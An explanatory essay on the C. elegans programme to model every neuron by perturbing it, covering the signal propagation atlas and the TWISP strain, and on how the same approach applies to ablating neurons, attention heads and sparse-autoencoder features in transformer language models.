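# Perturbing every unit to predict a neural network: what the C. elegans programme offers for artificial networks

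## What the C. elegans programme proposes

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long, with one of the smallest nervous systems that neuroscientists study. The hermaphrodite, the sex that most laboratories use, has 302 neurons (some counts give 300), and the male has about 80 more. These neurons let the worm crawl, feed, lay eggs, follow chemical and temperature gradients, and learn to avoid chemicals it has encountered alongside harm. In 1986 the biologist John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, which contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscle, and 600 gap junctions (electrical connections between cells). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, report that the map took 15 years to make and was a composite of sections from five animals.

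Forty years later, the field still does not accept any simulation of the whole nervous system as faithful. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not the strength or timing of those connections, and it leaves out the signalling molecules that neurons release to act on cells they do not touch.

People have tried to build on it anyway. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, put the diagram inside a physical model of the body. Nemaload, a project David Dalrymple ran at MIT, set out to collect the missing data by perturbing neurons in living worms with light. Dalrymple gave it up in 2012, according to a history of these attempts in the magazine Asterisk, which still called worm simulation an open problem in 2025. In a roadmap dated February 2026, OpenWorm (2026) describes a working model of 302 identical neurons that runs for 15 milliseconds, and lists automated validation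 among the missing parts. The roadmap calls this the "First Whole-Nervous-System Simulation", which overstates the result because the model leaves out the differences between neurons. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model with more detailed neurons, covers 136 of them and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical.

Reproducing a behaviour is weaker evidence for a model than it looks. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly because the trained network compensated for everything that was wrong with the brain. The researchers call the model biologically meaningless.

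### The proposal and its premises

In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023; later retitled *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*), Haspel, Boyden and colleagues propose to measure what the wiring diagram leaves out. They model each neuron as y = f(x) + noise, where x is the recent activity of all the cells that act on it, y is its own activity, and f may be strongly nonlinear. They plan to estimate f for every neuron and muscle cell, join the functions together, and connect the whole to a simulated body in a simulated world. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), Boyden and Körding describe the plan more simply as perturbing neuron A, seeing what happens to neuron B, and using each measured function as a node in the simulation.

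A perturbation here means a change that an experimenter makes to the activity of one or more units to observe the effects. A unit is whatever part the experimenter perturbs and measures. In the worm, each unit is a neuron. The plan rests on five premises.

1. Researchers can record every neuron. The usual method is calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when calcium enters an active cell. Haspel and colleagues want the whole body imaged at least ten times a second.
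2. Researchers can perturb every neuron. Optogenetics does this with proteins that make a cell respond to light. To avoid aiming a beam at single cells, Haspel and colleagues suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making the protein. A flash over the whole animal then activates two neurons on average, and the 10 to 15 per cent of worms with no light-sensitive neuron serve as controls.
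3. Researchers can tell which neuron is which in every animal. A strain called NeuroPAL helps here, because its neurons carry a pattern of colours that is the same from worm to worm. The identification need not be complete, since the experimenter can discard data from neurons that nobody can name.
4. Researchers can pool the data, that is, combine measurements from different animals as if they described one system.
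5. The fitted functions, once assembled, will behave like the animal. Haspel and colleagues set the bar at the worm's basic behaviours under a range of conditions, stimuli and perturbations, which is a good deal harder than producing a plausible crawl.

The worm meets some of these more fully than others today. Zanichelli and colleagues find no dataset that covers 90 per cent of the worm's neurons at once. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, at 1.7 images a second. Perturbation has progressed further, and its main achievement so far is the signal propagation atlas, a table of how head neurons responded when each of the others was stimulated. The number of experiments seems manageable. There are about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons, and Haspel and colleagues estimate that one automated setup could process 50,000 worms a year.

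The plan pools data across worms because one worm cannot supply enough. Imaging harms the animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hours over a worm's life, in sessions of 5 to 15 minutes. The proposal calls for roughly 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recording, so the data must come from hundreds of animals. Pooling them is legitimate only if two separate conditions hold.

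The first is that units have an identity, a property by which an investigator can recognise the same unit in different individuals. The worm's neurons are unusually easy to identify because its cells descend from the egg by a fixed sequence of divisions, and biologists have named each neuron. The second is conservation, the degree to which units with the same identity do the same thing in different individuals. Identity does not guarantee conservation, since an experimenter might find the neuron AVAL in two worms by its position and colours, yet see that stimulating it has different effects in each. Haspel and colleagues describe the nervous system as largely conserved in form and function, but they also cite evidence of variation between animals, and in their later text they call for a cohort of varied simulated worms instead of a single average one.

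### Why recording is not enough

Haspel and colleagues call it "essentially impossible" to fit the functions to recordings of an unperturbed worm, because many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. They therefore propose perturbing the neurons, even though recording alone would be much less work.

Part of the trouble is confounding. Two neurons may rise and fall together because one drives the other, or because a third, possibly unrecorded, neuron drives both. But the problem remains even when the experimenter knows all the inputs. Suppose neuron Z receives input from X and Y, with Z = pX + qY, and X and Y are always equally active. Then the recording determines only the sum p + q. The pair p = 2, q = 0 fits it as well as p = 0, q = 2, but if someone stimulates X alone, Z responds strongly in the first case and not at all in the second.

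Real neurons are rarely perfectly correlated, so a recording might eventually separate p from q, but it would have to be very long. If X and Y each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, their shared movement has a variance of 1.99 and their difference has a variance of 0.01, which leaves about 200 times less signal for telling which of the two matters. Stimulating both at random and independently, with a variance of 1 added to each, raises these variances to 2.99 and 1.01, a ratio of about 3. Haspel and colleagues report that in recordings of a few hundred neurons, the largest and smallest patterns of joint activity typically differ by a factor of thousands. They expect random stimulation to reduce that factor to 3 or less.

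The proposal also includes a simulation of 100 neurons, in which recording for longer improved the predictions somewhat and adding perturbations improved them greatly. The simulated neurons all obeyed one simple equation, so the simulation tests the statistical argument but isn't evidence that real worm neurons will be as easy to predict. The argument seems sound to the extent that the activity of the worm's neurons is correlated, and whole-brain recordings indicate that it is. The plan still uses recordings made without perturbations to test models fitted to perturbation data.

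### The parts of a transformer

The artificial networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. An early layer's output therefore reaches every later layer directly, unless a layer in between cancels it.

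Each layer computes using attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. An attention head carries information from one place in the text to another. For a given token, it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds a mixture of information from those places, in proportion to the weights, to the token's stream. An MLP neuron works on one token at a time. In the simplest design, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's stream, applies a fixed nonlinear rule such as "replace negative values with zero" to get its activity, and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that activity, to the stream.

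After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the network assigns to it as the next token. Logits are a language model's closest equivalent to muscle contractions. The units an experimenter perturbs can be MLP neurons, attention heads or learned features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that a separate algorithm extracts.

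### Local and effective functions

The function f in the worm proposal is a local input-output function, which describes how one unit's output depends on its direct inputs. An experimenter who stimulates one neuron and observes another instead measures the effective input-output function, which describes how a change in one unit affects another unit, or the behaviour, through all paths combined.

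A network of three parts is enough to show the difference. Let A be an MLP neuron in an early layer, B an MLP neuron in a later one, and C a logit, with

B = max(0, 2A + s)

C = A − B

The term s stands for everything else that reaches B. It belongs to the state, meaning everything that is active or set in the system when someone makes a perturbation. In a worm the state includes hunger and whether the animal is roaming or staying put; in a language model it is chiefly the text being processed. A affects C along two paths, directly and through B. Start from A = 1 and raise it to 2:

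| s | B before and after | C before and after | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, then 4 | −1, then −2 | −1 |
| −3 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 0 |
| −10 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 2 | +1 |

The local functions, given by the two equations, are the same in every row. The effect of A on C changes from negative to zero to positive because s determines how much of the change in A passes through B. Someone who tested only at s = −3, or who averaged equal numbers of tests at s = 0 and s = −10, would conclude that A has no influence on C. Haspel and colleagues make a related criticism of the existing worm measurements, which give average linear effects between pairs of neurons, whereas the simulation requires the full nonlinear effects.

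The effect also depends on the size of the perturbation. At s = −3, raising A by 0.5 raises C by 0.5, while raising A by 3 lowers C by 2. An ablation, which removes a unit's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value, is a perturbation of one particular size and direction, and its effect also depends on s. Setting A to zero raises C by 1 when s = 0 and lowers it by 1 when s = −10.

The worm programme needs local functions, but its experiments measure effective ones. To narrow the gap, Haspel and colleagues suggest keeping the light brief and dim, so that the response is less likely to spread through intermediate neurons, and perhaps slightly damping the activity of all neurons with a chemically controlled channel. In the example, this would keep B quiet, leaving only the direct path from A to C. But damping also changes the network's state, which can hide a connection. If it lowers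 s to −10, B never responds to A, and the experimenter records no connection where there is a strong one.

### The question of transfer

Researchers who have a transformer's weights don't need to estimate its local functions, because they can write them down exactly. They can also record every unit without noise, set any unit to any value, and rerun the same text with nothing else changed, which no worm experiment comes close to allowing. They don't need to build a simulation either, because they can run the network itself. But the weights don't show the effective functions in a usable form, meaning which units drive a particular output and in which texts. Because there are so many units and unlimited possible texts, researchers still have to choose what to perturb and in which states, and then show that the resulting map predicts the effects of new perturbations.

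The premises about recording and perturbing thus hold better for an artificial network than for the worm they were written for, and the premise about assembly becomes a question of whether a simpler map can substitute for the network. The premises about identity and conservation are much less certain. Each training run, the counterpart of an individual worm, starts from random weights, and nothing in the procedure gives neuron 1,000 the same job in every run. Units with the same job may still appear in different runs, under different numbers or spread over several neurons. If an investigator can recognise these units and they have the same effects in both networks, a map of one network is a start on the map of the other. Otherwise, each new network needs its own map.

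## Perturbing every neuron in the worm

The signal propagation atlas is the closest anyone has come to carrying out this plan. To make it, Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton University stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded the activity of the others (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310. Much of what the atlas can and cannot show depends on how they engineered the worm and ran the microscope.

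### The TWISP strain

The experiment needs one beam of light to make the calcium indicator glow and another to activate the protein that excites the neuron. With the usual proteins, the imaging beam also excites neurons. The indicator GCaMP6s absorbs best at 498 nanometres, and laboratories commonly light it at 488. Sharma, Randi and colleagues (2024) report in *TWISP* that Chrimson, a widely used light-gated channel, responds to 488-nanometre light at about 35 per cent of its maximum. Imaging a worm with Chrimson in every neuron would therefore stimulate its whole nervous system throughout the recording.

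To find a better combination, Sharma and colleagues bred worms that made a candidate light-sensitive protein in every neuron, shone 475- or 505-nanometre light on them, and scored how they moved. Worms with Chrimson or channelrhodopsin, the other standard choice, reacted to both wavelengths. Worms with GUR-3, which *C. elegans* makes naturally, reacted strongly at 475 nanometres and little or not at all at 505. A partner protein, PRDX-2, made the reaction more robust. The group could therefore image at 505 nanometres, which still excites GCaMP6s well, and leave the neurons mostly undisturbed. The test would miss an activation too weak to change how a worm moves, but Randi and colleagues also kept the imaging light well below the intensity that excites GUR-3.

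The other obstacle was toxicity, since large amounts of a light-sensitive protein in every neuron can kill a developing worm. Sharma and colleagues controlled the genes with a switch that responds to the drug dexamethasone, and gave the drug only for about the last 20 hours before adulthood. The finished strain, TWISP (transgenic worm for interrogating signal propagation), also carries the NeuroPAL colours used to identify each neuron.

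TWISP worms survive but are unhealthy. All ordinary worms develop from egg to adult within 70 hours, but only about half of TWISP worms do so within 94. Ordinary worms crawl at an average of 0.15 millimetres a second, and TWISP worms at 0.03 without the drug and 0.02 with it. Most of the slowing is therefore present before the drug switches on the stimulating protein, and Sharma and colleagues trace much of it to the combination of indicator and identifying colours. As Randi and colleagues acknowledge, it is an open question whether signals travel through these worms as they do through healthy ones.

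### One neuron every 30 seconds

Randi and colleagues held each worm still with tiny plastic beads and levamisole, a drug that paralyses muscle. The worm stayed awake, and its pharynx, the muscular organ that draws in food, kept pumping. The microscope imaged the whole head twice a second. Every 30 seconds, software randomly picked one of the neurons it had just located and aimed a pulsed infrared laser at it for half a second.

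The laser uses two-photon excitation, in which the protein responds only when it absorbs two photons at almost the same moment. This rarely happens except where the beam is most tightly focused, so the group could confine the stimulus to a spot about the size of one neuron in all three dimensions. When they moved the focus 4 micrometres above or below a neuron, it didn't respond. Haspel and colleagues had proposed expressing the light-sensitive protein at random to avoid aiming at single cells. The group aimed at single cells to make the atlas, which is harder but more exact.

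After each session, a person named the neurons by colour, position and size, and the group discarded recordings of neurons that nobody could name. They also discarded any stimulation that failed to excite its target, since otherwise a silent downstream neuron might mean only that the laser had missed. They chose the pulse length to evoke modest responses, about as large as those evoked by odours.

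Each session lasted up to 40 minutes, which allowed at most 80 stimulations. Across 113 animals, that makes at most about 9,000 stimulations and 75 hours of recording, less than a third of the 250 hours that Haspel and colleagues call for. Each stimulation counts as an observation for every other neuron that the software could track and a person could name. The group recorded 186 of the 188 head neurons at least once, but because some neurons are dim or crowded together, they observed some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

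The entry for each pair is the average change in the second neuron's brightness from the 30 seconds before stimulation to the 30 seconds after, across all trials and animals. Several entries match what biologists already believed. Stimulating AVER excites AVAR. AVER has many synapses onto AVAR, and both neurons take part in backward crawling. Stimulating SAADL inhibits OLLR, as researchers had predicted from the genes the two cells express.

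### Connected, not connected and undecided

Calcium traces fluctuate even without stimulation, so an average response means little without a measure of that fluctuation. Randi and colleagues compared each pair's responses with control recordings made without stimulation, using both the size of the change and how sharply the trace bent. After correcting for testing thousands of pairs, they gave each pair a q value. The 1,310 pairs with q below 0.05, just under 6 per cent of those measured, are called "functionally connected". Roughly one in 20 of these, perhaps 65 pairs, are false positives whose responses could have arisen without stimulation.

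A pair may fail this test because there is too little data, so the group ran a separate test for the absence of a connection. A pair passes this second test if the observations are good enough to rule out any response larger than a fixed margin, which the group set at 1.2 standard deviations of the control recordings. Pairs that pass are called "functionally non-connected". A large fraction of pairs pass neither test and count as undecided. For example, individual responses of the neuron ASGR to stimulation of AVJR look real, but the pair is undecided.

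A pair can easily end up undecided. Suppose two neurons have no connection, and their measured responses scatter with the same standard deviation, σ, as the controls. The average of n observations then has a standard error of σ/√n. If, after the correction for thousands of tests, the margin must lie three standard errors from the average, then 3/√n can be no more than 1.2, so n must be at least 7. A pair with three observations would stay undecided even if its measured average were exactly zero.

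This is why it is a mistake to enter an undecided pair into a model as a zero. A zero means that stimulating the first neuron has no effect on the second, and nobody knows whether that is true for these pairs. Filling in zeros also makes rarely observed neurons look isolated and removes weak connections first, although many weak inputs may together strongly affect the cell that receives them. The entry should be a range of possible effects, which the data have barely narrowed. Randi and colleagues call their count of connections a lower bound, yet in their simulation of the worm's activity they set every pair with q above 0.05 to zero.

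A "non-connected" pair can also have a small, nonzero response. If a pair had 59 observations and a steady response of half a standard deviation, its average would lie nearly four standard errors above zero and more than five below the margin. It could then pass both tests and count as both connected and non-connected. The group anticipated such cases, and in one later analysis they added a condition to remove responses that were very small but statistically significant.

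The atlas probably includes too few inhibitory connections. About 11 per cent of its connected pairs are inhibitory, while an estimate from gene expression puts the inhibitory share of synaptic contacts at around 20 per cent. An experimenter can see a neuron quieten only if it was already active, and the worms showed very little spontaneous activity under the dim imaging light. A simulation built on the atlas would have the same bias towards excitation.

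### The mismatch with the wiring diagram

The atlas and the wiring diagram agree on some broad points. Neurons joined by a direct synapse are more likely to be functionally connected than neurons without one, and the likelihood falls as the number of synapses on the shortest route rises. That route averages 2.1 steps for functionally connected pairs. The left and right members of a matched pair are eight times more likely to be connected than two neurons picked at random.

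But a large fraction of directly wired pairs passed the test for being non-connected, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. Some of these pairs may reflect how Randi and colleagues defined wiring. They counted two neurons as wired if even one of four mapped animals had a single synaptic contact between them, which includes connections that may be weak or unique to one worm. Other synapses may work only in states that a paralysed, quiet worm does not enter.

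A signal may reach a neuron by several routes, so the measured response should not be compared with the direct synapse alone. The group therefore used an existing simulation that sends signals along every path in the wiring diagram. It takes the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from gene expression, and treats ambiguous cases as excitatory. The group stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones.

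Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the R² over all pairs was below zero, which means the wiring-based predictions were less accurate than guessing the overall average for every pair. When Randi and colleagues fitted the connection strengths and signs to the measurements, without allowing any connection absent from the wiring diagram, the agreement improved but remained poor.

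One likely reason for the mismatch is that the simulation gives some connections the wrong sign. The neuron AFD has the molecular equipment to inhibit AIY through the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. The simulation also makes standard assumptions about timing and nonlinearity that may be wrong, so its failure can't be attributed to the wiring diagram alone.

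### Signals outside the wiring

Part of the mismatch may come from the peptides and other molecules that neurons release into the surrounding fluid. RID was a good neuron for testing this, because it has only a few weak outgoing synapses and biologists already thought it worked mainly through peptides. Stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, where the simulation predicted none. No synapse joins RID to any of them, and the shortest routes take two or three steps and depend on single contacts that appear in only one of the four wiring diagrams. However, all three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

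Randi and colleagues then repeated the measurements in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These worms cannot properly release the contents of dense-core vesicles, the packets in which neurons store peptides and transmitters such as serotonin. The responses of URX, ADL and AWB to RID shrank or vanished. RID was too dim for the standard analysis, so the group waived the rule that a stimulated neuron must itself visibly respond, which makes this evidence a little less clean than the rest of the atlas. Even so, the strong responses, missing wires, matching receptors and effect of the mutation are persuasive together.

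The group also used the mutants to search more widely for pairs that were connected in the ordinary TWISP worms but non-connected in the mutants, and found 53. Each pair had to pass the test for absence in the mutants, because with only 18 animals many pairs would seem to lose their connection through lack of data. Most of the 53 have a matching peptide and receptor. In one of them, stimulating the pharyngeal neuron M3L excites URYVL, although the two have no direct synapse. These signals were about as fast as the others in the atlas, some taking less than a second, although many biologists think of peptides as slow background modulators.

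The figure of 53 probably undercounts purely chemical links, since it leaves out undecided pairs and pairs that also communicate by synapse. However, some of the 53 may communicate through synapses instead. The mutation removes the chemical signals everywhere and throughout the worm's life, so it may change the state of the whole network and silence a synaptic pathway. Matching receptors make that less likely for a given pair but do not rule it out.

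### The two networks as wholes

The wiring and signalling networks might differ in single pairs of neurons but still share the same overall organisation. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested this for the 188 head neurons in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024; published in PRX Life in 2025). For each network, they recorded only whether each ordered pair of neurons was connected, which gave 3,250 wired connections and, from a 2024 release of the atlas data, 1,151 signalling connections. They then used an algorithm to sort the neurons of each network into communities with similar patterns of connection.

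It found 20 communities in the wiring and six in the signalling. The two groupings hardly match, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they agree only as much as expected by chance. The exception is the pharynx, whose neurons form a community in both networks, presumably because only two synaptic connections link them to the rest of the brain. The wiring also runs mainly from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons, while the signalling shows no clear direction.

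Sixteen neurons form a densely interlinked group of hubs in the signalling network, but only two of them, AVEL and AVER, which help drive backward crawling, are also hubs in the wiring. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's number of wired connections and its number of signalling connections is only 0.22.

These comparisons treat all unmeasured pairs as unconnected, along with every pair with q of 0.05 or more, including the undecided ones. Dvali and colleagues give the signalling network a density of 0.033, which is 1,151 connected pairs divided by all 35,156 possible pairs. Among the pairs that Randi and colleagues measured, the connected share was 0.056.

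The number of signalling connections a neuron has correlates at 0.71 with how often the experimenters observed it, so the two share about half of their variation. Uneven sampling alone would therefore produce some of the mismatch between the signalling network and the wiring. Dvali and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that the hubs have more connections than their sampling predicts and that some heavily observed neurons are not hubs. Their main results also held when they changed the thresholds, for instance by admitting weaker responses until the signalling network was as dense as the wiring. That brings back some undecided pairs but cannot add the unmeasured ones. The isolation of the pharynx and the prominence of AVEL and AVER look reliable, but the exact membership of the other communities looks much less certain.

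### A wiring-based model that works better

A second analysis of the atlas data, from the same laboratory, seems at first to contradict the earlier one. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024) fitted a simple model in which each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of the activity of the neurons wired to it, plus noise. They learned the weights from the stimulation recordings, allowing them only where the wiring diagram has a synapse. In animals left out of the fitting, the model's predictions matched the measured responses 92 per cent as well as repeated measurements matched each other. Scrambling the wiring diagram made the predictions far worse, and adding connections absent from the real diagram did not improve them.

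So the map of which neurons touch seems useful, provided that someone measures the strengths of the connections. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, told The Transmitter, in *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), that "most signaling is happening along the wires". The contrast between an R² below zero and a score of 92 per cent is less stark than it looks, because the two figures use different scales. The R² measures how well the earlier model matched the size of the average response in every pair, while the 92 per cent compares the later model's performance with the agreement between repeated measurements. That agreement may be low, because responses in the atlas vary so much between trials and animals.

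The result does not rule out signalling outside the wiring either. If a peptide carries an effect directly from one neuron to another in the worm, a model restricted to synapses can learn to pass that effect along a chain of two or three synapses instead and predict the response just as well. Creamer told The Transmitter that the wireless route may be very important for an individual connection, and that variability between animals may lead the model to underestimate it. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the group, suggested checking the model's pathways against a well-understood part of the worm, such as its sensory system. Until someone does, the model is good evidence that fitted wiring predicts responses, but weaker evidence about the routes the signals take.

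### What the atlas leaves unmeasured

Every entry in the atlas is an effective function that includes the influence of peptides, whereas a simulation needs the local function. Randi and colleagues rightly regard this as an advantage for studying how activity in one part of the brain drives another. They also note that inferring direct connections from effective ones might require cleaner signals than they have.

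Nearly all the stimulations had the same duration, so the atlas has little data on how a response grows with the size of the perturbation. The group did vary the pulse duration for the connection from AFD to AIY, from 100 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 50. One could fit a nonlinear function to measurements like these, but repeating them for 23,433 pairs would multiply the work several times. The atlas also omits the 114 neurons outside the head, including most of the motor neurons for crawling. Sharma and colleagues describe a way to mount a TWISP worm with both head and tail in view, which would fill part of this gap.

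All the worms were immobile, and the group averaged across whatever internal states the worms were in. Leifer told The Transmitter that he would like to induce a particular state, such as hunger, and see how the signalling changes. His laboratory also plans to use optical sensors to track peptide release.

No larger atlas seems to have replaced this one. A later conference abstract from the group, *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, still cites the 2023 recordings. Some researchers have returned to recordings made without targeted stimulation. In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) pooled such recordings from 21 worms and estimated how each neuron's activity influences the others a fraction of a second later. Their method assumes a particular form for the noise, and they show that unrecorded neurons bias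 the estimates. They report better agreement with the wiring diagram than earlier methods. That agreement can't replace stimulating the neurons and measuring the response, because the raw wiring predicted the atlas poorly.

Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron at a time, so they could not detect a cell that responds only when two of its inputs are active together. They name simultaneous stimulation of several neurons as a next step. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes what seems to be the closest worm experiment, an imaging study in which inhibiting multiple hub neurons disrupted the pattern of correlations across the brain. Trivedi and two co-authors (2024) describe a microscope, built for larval zebrafish, that uses holograms to activate any chosen set of neurons at once, in three dimensions, while it records the whole brain.

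## Perturbing every unit in an artificial network

A small language model could plausibly run 1,000 times a second, so an experimenter could match the number of stimulations behind the whole worm atlas in about nine seconds. Designing the experiments is harder. The experimenter has to decide which units to perturb, what activity to substitute for a unit's own, and what to measure afterwards. These decisions can change whether a unit looks essential or idle.

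### Neurons, heads and learned features

Attention heads are the coarsest of the usual units. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has only 144 of them, so testing every one is easy, but a single head may do different jobs in different texts. The model's 36,864 MLP neurons are finer units, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the network may spread one piece of information over many neurons.

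Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to copy the activity at one place in the large one, by way of a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero:

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

x ≈ Df + b

Here x is the activity to copy, for example the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one token, and f lists the activities of the features, which may number in the thousands. The function g usually replaces negative values with zero. Training sets W, D, b and c so that the copy is accurate while few features are active at once. Each feature has a fixed pattern, which is a column of D, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a particular name. To ablate a feature, an experimenter subtracts its pattern, scaled by its activity, from x and then runs the rest of the network.

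The copy is never exact, so some of the activity belongs to no feature. The features also depend on both the network and the SAE. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the features are not a unique decomposition of the activity. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, adds that a circuit (a small set of connected units that produces a behaviour) built from SAE features may partly reflect which features were chosen. The paper instead trains transformers in which most weights are zero, but this does not help researchers map an existing model.

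Ordinary neurons may be better units for describing circuits than is usually thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared MLP neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The task was to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", along with three harder versions. They ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top few, replaced all the others with their mean activity, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of it, and replacing those 200 instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

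Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, the sum of all its neurons' patterns, instead of the neurons' activity. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons therefore seem a reasonable first choice for short grammatical tasks like these, because they need no extra training and leave nothing out. However, a person may still be unable to understand a small circuit.

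The experimenter also has to choose where in the text to perturb a neuron, because a neuron has a separate activity at every token. Arora and colleagues count each of these activities as a separate unit.

### What to put in place of the activity

Setting a unit to zero is the simplest ablation, but it can mislead. Suppose that a neuron's activity always lies between 4 and 6, and that a later neuron computes max(0, activity − 3), so its output varies between 1 and 3. If the experimenter sets the first neuron to zero, the later one also drops to zero, a value it never otherwise takes, and everything after it receives inputs unlike any in training. The network's output may then get much worse. This would show that the network depends on the first neuron being somewhere around 5, which a constant could supply, but not that it uses the variation between 4 and 6, which is the only information the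 neuron carries about the text.

Replacing the activity with its mean, here 5, leaves the later neuron at 2 and removes only the variation. This is why many researchers prefer mean ablation. But the mean can be an abnormal value too. A neuron that is at 0 in half of all texts and at 10 in the rest has a mean of 5, a value it never takes. Zero is the more natural choice for this neuron. The mean also depends on which texts are used to compute it.

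A third option is to take the value from another input. The experimenter writes a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one respect and call for different answers, such as "The parent" and "The parents", then runs both and copies the unit's activity from one run into the other. The new value is always one that the network produces. But a unit with the same activity on both prompts will show no effect, however much both answers depend on it. A minimal pair about singular and plural can reveal units that distinguish the two, but not those that make the network produce a verb at all.

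Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a unit's activation with the constant that least harms the network's performance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, implements this by starting from the unit's mean activation and adjusting it step by step until the network's errors on the task stop falling. If the search finds the best constant, the remaining damage comes from losing the unit's variation. This method requires a separate search for every unit.

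The choice of replacement value does not always matter. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) ablated sets of neurons in six large models and found similar results whether the replacements were zeros, means or values from alternative prompts. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which results varied with both the replacement and the measure. Trying at least two replacements on the units that matter most is a precaution that takes little extra work.

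### What to measure

For a question with one right answer and one obvious wrong one, researchers usually measure the logit difference, which is the right token's logit minus the wrong one's. It changes smoothly, so it registers small effects, but it doesn't register anything that raises or lowers both logits by the same amount. This helps when the experimenter only wants to know what separates the two answers, but can mislead otherwise.

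Accuracy is easier to explain than the logit difference but much coarser. A perturbation that cuts the logit difference from 3.7 to 0.1 leaves the answer correct, so accuracy does not change.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next, so it is higher when that token was less probable. Researchers average it over long stretches of text, so they don't need to choose a particular task, but averaging hides the effects of specialised units. If ablating a neuron adds 2 to the loss on one token in 10,000 and changes nothing elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.0002.

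Some experiments measure a quantity inside the network instead. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B for each of six emotions. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each pushed the stream in that direction, then zeroed the top ones and measured how far the stream still pointed that way. This measure fell sharply when they zeroed two to four neurons per layer, then barely changed as they zeroed up to 128. Some fall was almost inevitable because they used the same direction to rank the neurons and to measure the effect. It is more informative that so few neurons produced most of the fall, although testing the emotional tone of the generated text would have been more convincing.

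### The gradient shortcut

Running the network once for every unit is slow, but calculus offers an estimate of all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (new activity − old activity) × derivative of the output measure with respect to that activity

The derivative is the rate at which the measure changes when the activity changes slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives this derivative for every unit. With a minimal pair, the experimenter needs two forward passes (ordinary runs of the network) to get the activities and one backward pass to get the derivatives. Han and colleagues applied this method, called attribution patching, to every MLP neuron in models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

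The estimate assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate between the old activity and the new one. This assumption can fail in the three-part network from the first section, where B = max(0, 2A + s) and C = A − B. At s = −3 and A = 1, B is off and the derivative of C with respect to A is 1, so the estimate predicts that raising A by 3 will raise C by 3. But B switches on along the way, so C falls by 2.

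Saturation causes the opposite failure. Suppose the measure is the probability of the right answer out of two, the logit difference is 8, and one unit supplies all of it. The probability is 0.9997, so close to its ceiling that the derivative is only 0.0003. The shortcut predicts that removing the unit will lower the probability by about 0.003, but the true fall is 0.5. Measuring the logit difference avoids this problem, but attention weights and many neurons inside the network can saturate in the same way, and no choice of output measure will prevent that.

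Integrated gradients reduces both errors by averaging the derivative at several points between the old and new activities. In the three-part network, the derivative is 1 as A rises from 1 to 1.5 and −1 as A rises from 1.5 to 4, so the average is −2/3. Multiplying this by the change in A, which is 3, gives the correct answer of −2. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for this method and still found it less accurate than RelP, which needs only one. RelP holds certain nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values while it computes the derivatives. The group tested both methods against real ablations in the original model, as any shortcut should be tested.

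### The cost of testing every neuron

A model with 28 layers of 8,960 MLP neurons each has 250,880 MLP neurons. Ablating each in turn on one prompt takes 250,880 forward passes, or about 251 seconds if the hardware runs 1,000 passes a second. This assumes one replacement value per neuron, applied at every token at once.

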